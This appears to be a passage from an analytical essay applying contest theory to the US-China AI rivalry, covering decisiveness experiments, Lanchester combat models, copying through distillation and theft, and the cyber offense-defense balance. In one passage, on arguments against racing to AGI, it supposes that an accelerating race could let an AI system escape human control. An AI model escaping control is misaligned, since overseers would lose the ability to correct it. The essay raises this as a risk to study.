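It mattered to these subjects whether p was a probability or a share. In the race models, sharing the benefits of AI makes rivals compete less intensely by shrinking the prize spread S. The experiment suggests that dividing a prize might also reduce effort even when the average reward for an extra unit of effort stays the same.

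Effort was highest when the best performer always won, as theory predicts. The lottery also gives the whole prize to one player, but performance has less effect on who wins it. The difference between the two contests is therefore more like a change in m than a change in prize concentration.

### How overspending hides the effect of decisiveness

Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory test of Tullock's contest in 1989 to see how noise affects effort. Many experiments since then have used either a lottery, with m = 1, or an all-pay auction, the limit as m goes to infinity. Subjects depart from the theory by different amounts in the two, which makes it harder to measure the effect of decisiveness by comparing them. Chowdhury and colleagues report that people usually spend more than the equilibrium amount in lotteries, but not necessarily in two-player all-pay auctions.

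Suppose the prize is 100. In theory, each of two players spends 25 in the lottery (m = 1) and an average of 50 in the auction (infinite m). If subjects actually spent 40 and 50, switching from the lottery to the auction would raise spending by 25% instead of 100%. An analyst who saw only the lottery spending and applied the arming formula, m = 4x/S, would wrongly conclude that m was 1.6, even though the experimenter had fixed the prize at 100 and m at 1.

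Proposed explanations for overspending include mistakes, slow learning, impulsiveness, a wish to do better than the other player and enjoyment of winning. Enjoyment of winning has the same effect as a larger prize. A player who values winning at 60 on top of the 100 in cash will spend 40 at m = 1, which is the amount the formula gives for S = 160. Governments may also value winning for its own sake, and estimates of AI's economic value would not include this part of S.

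Overspending typically declines when people repeat a simple one-round contest, as it should if it comes mostly from mistakes. But in some experiments on longer struggles, such as a siege or a tug-of-war, the gap between actual and predicted effort did not shrink over time. A rivalry over AI looks more like these longer struggles, because each side's position depends on what happened before.

Average spending can also match the equilibrium prediction when individual behavior does not. In all-pay auctions, subjects tend to spend either a lot or very little, whereas in equilibrium two equal players would be equally likely to spend any amount from zero to the value of the prize.

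In 2019, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta ran an experiment with both rules in a setting closer to conflict, the attack and defense of a network that fails if the attacker takes any one of its targets. Such a network favors the attacker even if φ is 1 at each target. With three targets and an even contest for each, the defender holds all of them only one time in eight. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, behavior supported the theory under the auction rule but not under the lottery rule (m = 1), which modellers use more than any other value of m.

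### Unequal players and repeated play

Experiments support the prediction that in a very unequal contest the weaker side gives up and the stronger side eases off. Chowdhury and colleagues call this the discouragement effect and report that it is larger for weaker players.

The paradox of power seems to predict the opposite, that poorer contenders fight harder. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested this prediction in 24 experiments with 279 subjects and found support for it. The two results are compatible because the alternatives to fighting differ. A weak player in a contest for an outside prize can keep whatever it doesn't spend, but in the guns-and-butter model the other side can seize whatever a player produces, so the player gains less by holding back. Whether a country that is behind in AI gives up or puts more into arms may depend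 on how safe its economy would be if it stopped competing.

In *Decisiveness, peace, and inequality in games of conflict*, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2017) designed two games to isolate the effect of decisiveness among players with unequal access to productive resources. The players met for a fixed number of rounds. In the Noisy Conflict game, each player's chance of winning depended on relative spending, while in the Decisive Conflict game, the higher spender always won. The two games can be compared on conflict spending, inequality in final wealth and the likelihood of lasting peace.

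The contest rule should matter for inequality because a steeper rule raises the payoff a richer player can guarantee itself and lowers the payoff a poorer one can. Suppose two players in a guns-and-butter contest have 150 and 100 units, and the winner takes everything the two produce. If the higher spender wins, the richer player can guarantee itself about 50 by spending slightly more than its rival's entire resources. If a lottery with m = 1 decides the winner, the most it can guarantee is an average of 34. The poorer player can guarantee itself an average of 13 in the lottery but nothing when the higher spender always wins.

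The effect on peace is harder to predict. The decisive rule gives the richer player a better chance to seize everything, but it also gives the poorer one less reason to resist. If players know which round is the last, purely selfish ones should fight in that round whichever rule applies, so they have no reason to hold back earlier. Any lasting peace must then come from something else, such as trust or a wish to be fair.

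In a separate experiment, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* that some groups stopped fighting under repeated play, often after heavy conflict in the early rounds. Nuclear powers can't learn to stop by fighting a few trial wars first, as students can when a lost round costs them only a little money.

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) let pairs of participants build up arms while they earned money. Only the better-armed player could attack. A balance of power helped to keep the peace, but parity in this game removed the opportunity to attack as well as reducing the temptation. Real states can attack even when they are less well armed, as in a preventive war.

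### Battle without luck

Lanchester's equations describe combat in which chance plays no part. Vandenbroucke (2024), in *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, uses a version with reinforcements. If A and B are the two sides' forces, they change at the rates

dA/dt = −bB + r

dB/dt = −aA + s

Here a is the number of B's units that each of A's units destroys per month, b is the number of A's units that each of B's units destroys per month, and r and s are monthly reinforcements. Without reinforcements, A wins whenever aA² is larger than bB², which is Lanchester's square law. If the two sides' units are equally good, 110 units defeat 100 with about 46 survivors, and 101 defeat 100 with about 14.

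The stronger side always wins, so the decisiveness m is infinite. The square in the formula describes how numbers and quality combine into strength, though it is easy to mistake for a decisiveness of 2. An army with half as many units as its enemy needs each unit to be four times as effective to match it in strength.

Reinforcements can reverse the result. Suppose A starts with 100 units and receives 5 a month, B starts with 120 and receives 2 a month, and each unit destroys 0.1 enemy units a month. The side with the larger total of initial force plus ten times its monthly reinforcements then wins. That total is 150 for A and 140 for B, so A wins, after about 24 months. A historian who recorded only the initial forces would see the smaller army win and might attribute the win to luck. Enough cases like this would make m look low even if chance played no part.

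Researchers have compared Lanchester's equations with records of Gettysburg, Iwo Jima, Kursk and the Ardennes. Vandenbroucke applies them to the whole Pacific War and finds that a simple version reproduces both sides' pattern of losses in ship tonnage. This fit is evidence about how forces wear each other down, but it doesn't measure how often Japan would have won if the same war had been fought many times, which is what m concerns.

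T. N. Dupuy's Second World War data, which Hirshleifer used, are more useful for this purpose because they relate success to relative forces. German units were more effective, but how much this affected the results depends on m. If, for illustration, each German unit had been worth 1.2 Allied ones, the Germans would have won 55% of battles between equal numbers at m = 1 and 71% at m = 5. Battles between equal numbers therefore can't separate quality from decisiveness. A researcher would need to find the force ratio at which the Allies had an even chance, 1.2 to 1 in this example, and then measure how quickly their chances improved as the ratio rose above it.

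### Estimating m from battles

Jia and colleagues report that few studies estimate contest functions from real data, and their review gives no value of m for war. They mention two studies of conflict, by Rotte and Schmidt and by Hwang, that use numbers of personnel as a proxy for effort.

Even with perfect data, estimating m precisely would take many battles. Suppose the true m is 1 and one side always outnumbers the other by 1.5 to 1. After 100 battles, the 95% margin of error would be about ±1, so the data would be consistent with anything from m = 0, where troop numbers don't matter, to m = 2. If the larger side had only 10% more troops, the same precision would take about 1,800 battles.

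The number of soldiers is also far from a perfect measure of a side's effort, which includes morale, intelligence and logistics. Jia and colleagues see no way to add these to the count. Random errors in the count would tend to push the estimate of m toward zero, because some apparent advantages would not be real.

The errors are unlikely to be random, because commanders decide whether to fight. An outnumbered army may accept battle only when it has good ground or better troops. Suppose m is 3 and armies outnumbered by 1.5 to 1 fight only when each of their soldiers is worth 1.3 of the enemy's. The larger army then has a real advantage of 1.15 to 1 and wins 61% of the time. Someone who counted only soldiers would put m at about 1.1.

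A poor measure of effort can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect of effort on winning. Jia and colleagues mention that Collier and Hoeffler suggested using casualties to measure effort in civil wars. In the Lanchester battle between 110 units and 100, the winner loses 64 units and the loser loses all 100, so by this measure the loser appears to have made the greater effort.

Effort also responds to how the contest is going. In professional basketball, teams with a large lead rest their best players, and teams with no hope of reaching the playoffs may stop trying. Jia therefore dropped every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, and every regular-season game after March 31. Military historians have far fewer cases, so they can't discard them as freely. Another remedy is to find something that affects the result only by changing effort. Researchers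 on civil conflict have used rainfall in this way, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for a rivalry between great powers.

If one group of contestants wins every meeting with another, a larger estimated gap between them always fits the data slightly better, so no finite estimate is best. A short run of wars that the stronger side always won would therefore put no upper bound on m.

Choosing between the ratio and difference forms is even harder. Jia and colleagues report that the main functional forms are practically indistinguishable with data, and that studies comparing two of the closest candidates have reached opposite conclusions. For example, when 120 units face 100, the larger side wins 59.0% of the time under a ratio form with m = 2 and 59.9% under a difference form with a coefficient of 0.02. It would take about 13,000 such battles for that gap to be twice the standard error.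 The two forms differ sharply when one side has no forces, which is the case that determines whether an unarmed truce is stable, but battles between armies provide no evidence about that case.

Jia and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which compare how probable the observed results are under each form. These methods give a clear measure of which form the data support, but they can't supply evidence about forces that never fought each other.

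### From battles to wars

Even a good estimate of m for battles would not be an estimate for wars. Vandenbroucke cites military historians who see wars as long processes of attrition. One of them, O'Brien, begins a book with "There were no decisive battles in World War II".

Häfner (2012), in *Clausewitz on Auctions*, models a war as a tug-of-war that ends when one side has won a set number of battles more than the other. In each battle, one fighter from each side chooses how much effort to make, and the greater effective effort always wins. The result is still uncertain because neither fighter knows beforehand how motivated the other is.

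Häfner uses the model to justify Tullock's formula for war as a whole. A side's strength here is its fighting ability times its highest possible motivation. Under Häfner's assumptions, a side with 1.5 times its rival's strength wins each battle 60% of the time, as in a lottery with m = 1. If winning the war takes a lead of n battles, the side's odds of winning the war are its odds of winning a battle raised to the power n. It therefore wins the war 69% of the time when n = 2 and 88% of the time when n = 5.

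The decisiveness of this war, m, depends on what the researcher measures. It is infinite if the researcher measures effort on the battlefield. If the researcher measures strength instead, m is 1 for each battle and n for the war. Someone who estimated m from battles and used it to predict wars would greatly underestimate the stronger side's chances.

Effort can also mislead in Häfner's model. Fighting is fiercest when the advantaged side is close to defeat and eases as that side nears victory, so the records of such a war would seem to show the stronger side trying hardest when it was losing.

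Wars can also end before either side runs out of forces. In Vandenbroucke's model, a side may quit when its casualties become politically intolerable. Suppose 110 units face 100 of equal quality, but the larger side gives up after losing 30. By then the smaller side has lost about 34. If it can tolerate those heavier losses, it wins a war that it would have lost if both had fought to the end. Counts of ships or soldiers don't measure the difference in tolerance that decides this result.

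### Students, armies and AI powers

Experiments can test whether people respond to a known decisiveness parameter m as the theory predicts. They can't show how decisive the rivalry over AI is, because the experimenter chooses m. The most useful findings for AI are that people compete harder when one player wins the whole prize than when players share it, that weaker players tend to give up when they can keep what they don't spend, and that the rules of a contest are hard to infer from what players spend.

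Governments and companies may not behave like students playing for small sums. The students risk some money, but not a disaster that could kill both players. States also act as groups. Ahn and colleagues found in an experiment that people put less into a contest as members of a group than as individuals, probably because each leaves the effort to others. But Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam found that real group identities played a crucial role in starting and intensifying conflict, while artificial ones did not. National AI programs could involve both effects, which push spending in opposite directions.

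In *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) added a survey on US-China relations to an experiment on economic prospects and conflict, and they conclude that the survey supports the real-world relevance of their findings. This agreement is some reassurance that the result isn't peculiar to the game, but survey respondents don't have to suffer the consequences of a war or explain it to voters.

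Battle records involve real stakes, but they come from fighting, not research. An estimate of m from infantry battles might apply to a war fought with AI-enabled drones, if numbers and losses worked in a similar way, but it can't be used to judge whether a laboratory with 10% more computing power is likely to make the next discovery first.

Jia and colleagues write that good data for such an estimate would come from contests with two contestants, prizes and abilities known to everyone in advance, and no long-term benefits carried from one contest to the next. Competition over AI meets none of these conditions, since it involves several companies and governments, nobody knows what winning is worth, and whoever leads in one generation of models can use them to build the next.

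## How decisive is the rivalry over AI?

Judging how decisive the rivalry over AI is requires evidence from AI itself, since infantry battles can't show it. That evidence bears on two separate relationships: how much a rival's AI improves with more effort, and how much power better AI gives one rival over another.

### From effort to capability to power

Suppose that A and B put in efforts x and y, and that each side's AI capability equals its effort raised to a power α, the research exponent. A's odds of prevailing equal the ratio of the two capabilities raised to a power γ, the power exponent. Then

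odds = (x^α / y^α)^γ = (x/y)^(αγ)

Overall decisiveness, m, is therefore α times γ. If α is 0.5 and γ is 4, m is 2. With twice B's effort, A has about 1.41 times B's capability and wins with odds of 4 to 1.

An m of 2 could also come from α = 2 and γ = 1. Both cases give the same incentive to spend, but a stolen model is worth a different amount in each. A theft that raised a state's capability by 10% would multiply its odds by 1.46 if γ were 4 and by 1.1 if γ were 1.

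Overall decisiveness equals the product of the exponents only if research involves no luck. Suppose chance typically multiplies or divides A's lead in capability by about 1.65. With α = 0.5 and γ = 4, overall decisiveness near parity then falls from 2 to about 1.2. Better AI could give a large advantage in a conflict even though extra spending on AI gives only a small one.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

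The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of this index was American, and Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, were four months behind the best closed ones.

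Other estimates are percentages. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10 to 15% over the year before. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. A month later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

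Part of the disagreement is about method. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare the Chinese model with the next better American model or the next worse one, or fit smooth curves to both countries' scores. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026 with an Epoch score of 151.6, came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which scores higher, and eight months after GPT-5, which scores lower. The uncertainty ranges of all three scores overlap.

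Percentages can mislead more seriously, because these scores have no natural zero. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158 on Epoch's index, and the original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126. GPT-4's score is only 20% lower despite three years of progress, so a gap of 3% may be larger than it looks.

Combining such a gap with spending data gives an absurdly low value for α. The AI Index reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, and The Next Web (2026) reports that the United States outspends China 23 to 1. If 23 times the spending produced a 2.7% lead in capability, α would be less than 0.01, and doubling a laboratory's budget would improve its AI by about half a percent. The Next Web cautions that the spending ratio "may be less dramatic than it appears". Figures for private investment exclude government money and everything that Chinese developers learn from American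 models.

Measuring a lead in months avoids the problem of a scale with no true zero, but the size of the advantage then depends on how fast capability grows. A seven-month lead is a 1.5-fold advantage if capability doubles every year and a 3.8-fold advantage if it grows tenfold every year.

### What copying does to decisiveness

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the sources of Chinese capability into two groups. China's own computing power, talent and data make up the homegrown part. The part derived from the United States includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

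Copying can be added to the chain as a number c between 0 and 1. Suppose the laggard's capability is a weighted average, on a logarithmic scale, of what it could build alone and what the leader has, with weight c on the leader. The leader's advantage is then (x/y)^(α(1 − c)), and overall decisiveness is

m = αγ(1 − c)

With α = 0.5, γ = 4 and c = 0.5, m falls from 2 to 1. A state that puts in twice its rival's effort then wins 67% of the time instead of 80%, because half of what it gains also reaches its rival.

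A country seven months behind the United States could be making nearly all its own progress or copying heavily. If American companies paused, an independent country would catch up in seven months, but one that depended on American models would slow down too. So tilmanr and Schaeffer think the important question for American companies considering a slowdown is how large the gap would be if they did. They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot to Chinese capability and seems relatively easy to restrict.

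Even a method that everyone can copy may help a leader more than a laggard. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of an algorithm that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run with 100,000 times the computing power 4 times as efficient. If both developers adopt it, the larger one's advantage in effective computing power grows from 100,000-fold to about 364,000-fold, which would raise α in the formula by about 11%. Publication therefore does less to level a race when developers' computing budgets are very unequal.

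### Is the race speeding up?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released data on how the company's models had improved since 2022. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, measured after a model's first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation organization METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

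If capability has accelerated as much as loss, a lead of a given number of months is now a larger advantage than in 2025. But loss does not measure the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A difference of that size on the Epoch index is more than twice the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

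The slope may also have steepened because OpenAI was catching up to where it should have been. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits gw's account. He nevertheless thinks the data should increase confidence that progress is accelerating. He also doubts Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, though OpenAI's test set is small.

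Broader measures of capability don't show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). As a possible explanation, METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. An earlier acceleration also appeared on only some measures. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four metrics when companies introduced reasoning models, but not on the fourth, a coding test with only five attempts and no outside tools.

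The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, which put it ahead, and Anthropic took the lead after its own rate doubled in late 2025. If both changes came from the same new training method, as nostalgebraist suspects, a company in this industry can lose its lead when a rival adopts an existing method, which would point to a high c.

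None of this is an estimate of m, because OpenAI's curve tracks one company over time, while m concerns how a difference in effort between rivals changes the result. Anthropic has now published a curve too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). But companies measure loss on different data and divide text into units differently, as Mowshowitz points out, so the distance between the two curves does not measure one company's lead over the other. Even if it did, estimating m would also require knowing what each company spent, which the curves do not show.

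### Can a small lead grow into dominance?

The strongest argument that AI is highly decisive is that a lead compounds. If the best AI also does the best AI research, the leader improves faster than its rivals until it has a decisive strategic advantage over all of them. Whether a lead compounds depends on how the speed of progress changes as capability, K, increases. The table shows what happens to a 10% lead over a rival when neither side copies the other.

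| Speed of progress is proportional to | Lead when the rival's capability has grown 4-fold | Lead when it has grown 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| √K | 5% | 3% |
| K | 10% | 10% |
| K² | 57% | 1,000% |

In the last row, the leader ends up with 11 times its rival's capability. Such growth can't last, since the equation soon gives infinite capability, but a short period of it could be enough to decide a rivalry. In the first row, progress becomes relatively harder and the lead shrinks. The dispute over compounding is largely about which row describes AI research once AI does most of it. Davidson thinks that algorithms that work better at large scale probably count only slightly against a runaway acceleration.

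In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain a decisive strategic advantage. They picture progress as a series of capability levels and argue that a one-level lead need not give dominance at any point in the series. Dominance might require being at level 30 while a rival is at level 15. The same can be true in a steep contest. If each level adds 10% more capability and γ is 4, a state one level ahead wins 59% of the time, and a state 15 levels ahead wins 99.7% of the time. A large enough lead can therefore give a decisive strategic advantage at any positive γ, and the practical question is whether any state can get that far ahead.

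Several of their reasons for doubting it concern research and copying. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up. A laggard can distill the leader's models through ordinary paid access. It can also steal them, since AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and only the fifth would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A desperate laggard could also sabotage the leader's data centers.

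Stealing a model helps a lagging rival less when progress is very fast. If capability doubles every year, the current model is 1.2 times as capable as one stolen three months ago. If capability grows tenfold every year, it is 1.8 times as capable. The thief also needs enough chips and skilled staff to run the stolen model and improve it.

They also doubt that γ is high, citing Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who infer from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that countries are unlikely to turn AI quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength still depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which even a country with excellent software must manufacture. Slow progress in robotics would keep γ low for some years even if software improved explosively.

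Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that an explosive acceleration would make people more likely to lose control of AI. If they did, no country would have a decisive strategic advantage, however far ahead it had been. This risk reduces the expected prize for racing but not the decisiveness of the race, because effort may still determine whose system escapes control.

They do not consider any of these arguments conclusive. Better algorithms might bring returns that do not diminish, and AI might help companies secure their models.

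### One finish line or several?

The compounding argument also assumes that both countries are competing for the same thing. JPMorganChase says the United States concentrates on the most capable models, while China increasingly focuses on deployment through rapid adoption at home, low-cost open models that are good enough, and technology exports to the developing world. A country can lead in one area and trail in the other, so a contest model would need a separate decisiveness parameter for each area.

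Several contests usually divide the gains more evenly than one. Suppose the United States has a 60% chance of winning any contest. In a single contest, it gets everything 60% of the time. If the same value is spread over ten independent contests, it still gets 60% on average, but has a 0.6% chance of winning all ten. The contests for AI are unlikely to be independent, because a large enough lead in research could help a country win all the others.

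Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a different reason to doubt that reaching AGI first would be decisive. A state that built and controlled AGI would still face the risks of misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines, so it could not simply use its new power as it liked. They also argue that no race to AGI was under way when they wrote. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, talent still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many advanced models had open weights. They cite 2025 research that found no good evidence that China was racing to build AGI. These observations are about behavior, which can change faster than the technology does.

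### Does AI favor attackers?

AI could also change the attacker's advantage, φ, which is separate from α, γ and c. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call AI's offense-defense balance in cybersecurity "yet unknown", and the evidence they give is mixed. The weak security of AI companies favors attackers. But cyberattacks have seldom had a large effect, even in wars involving leading cyber powers, though much of that record predates capable AI agents. A well-funded AI project could also use many AI systems to find and fix its own vulnerabilities.

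Lorica writes that lower loss has coincided with advances in cybersecurity. A model that is better at finding flaws helps attackers exploit them and defenders fix them, so we can't tell from this progress alone whether φ has risen or fallen.

Evaluators often test a model's offensive skill by having it break into a simulated network with no active defender. This can show that an attack is possible and what resources it takes, but it can't measure φ. The attacker's odds of winning are φ(x/y)^m, where x is the attacker's effort and y is the defender's. As y approaches zero, the attacker almost always wins, whatever the value of φ. If m = 1 and the defender puts in 1% of the attacker's effort, the attacker succeeds 91% of the time at φ = 0.1, which strongly favors defense, and 99.9% of the time at φ = 10, which strongly favors attack.

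Designers can harden a test network in advance, which counts as some defensive effort, but a real defender also notices intruders, removes them and restores damaged systems. To test the balance between attack and defense, evaluators would give both sides the same model and budget. If attackers succeeded in 30% of runs, their odds would be 30 to 70, so φ would be 0.43. Evaluators would have to repeat the test at several budgets, because the balance may shift as both sides invest more.

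An advantage for cyber attackers would have opposing effects on the rivalry. It would make models easier to steal, which raises c and so lowers m, but it would also make sabotage more tempting. Strong cyber defense would not necessarily be safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became immune to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, a rival determined to stop one would have only missiles left.

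They also think AI could increase the advantage of a nuclear first strike. Autonomous weapons might disable command systems very quickly, and AI-based intelligence might locate submarines and missiles.

### What data would identify each parameter?

Separate evidence is possible for each quantity, at least in principle.

| Quantity | Data that would help | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Research exponent, α | Capability of developers whose budgets differ for outside reasons, such as a delayed chip shipment | Companies keep budgets and unreleased models secret |
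| Copying, c | A laggard's progress before and after it loses access to the leader's models | Other restrictions often change at the same time |
| Power exponent, γ | Results of conflicts or realistic exercises between similar forces with unequal AI | Very few cases |
| Attacker's advantage, φ | Results at equal budgets, with each side attacking in turn | Requires active defenders |
| Prize spread, S | What each side would give up to avoid losing | Governments may not know, or may bluff |

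The restrictions on China that Ahmed describes come close to a natural experiment on copying. If the Chinese lag grew from four months to nine after a crackdown on distillation, that would suggest heavy dependence on American models. But export controls on chips also reduce Chinese developers' own effort, y, which could also lengthen the lag. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare Chinese developers that lost access to American models with others that lost access only to chips.

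Companies could supply some of the missing data now by publishing, alongside their loss curves, how much computing power and staff time went into each model. That would help researchers begin to estimate α. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing even the loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

### Beliefs about decisiveness

Rivals decide how much to spend based on how decisive they believe the contest is, but its actual decisiveness determines how their spending affects who wins. Suppose two equal states compete for a prize spread of 100, and both believe that m is 2 when it is 0.5. In the ratio form, each spends 50, four times what it would spend if it knew the true value. Because their efforts are equal, each wins half the time at either value of m, so they have no reason to correct the mistake based on the outcome.

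The error matters more to a state that tries to pull ahead. If it spends 1.5 times as much as its rival, it expects to win 69% of the time but wins 55%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that racing can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a country that races may convince its rival that racing is necessary. Charts of AI progress might also convince governments that they need to race. If they take OpenAI's loss curve as proof that leads have started to compound, they may race harder even if gw is right that the company was only catching up.
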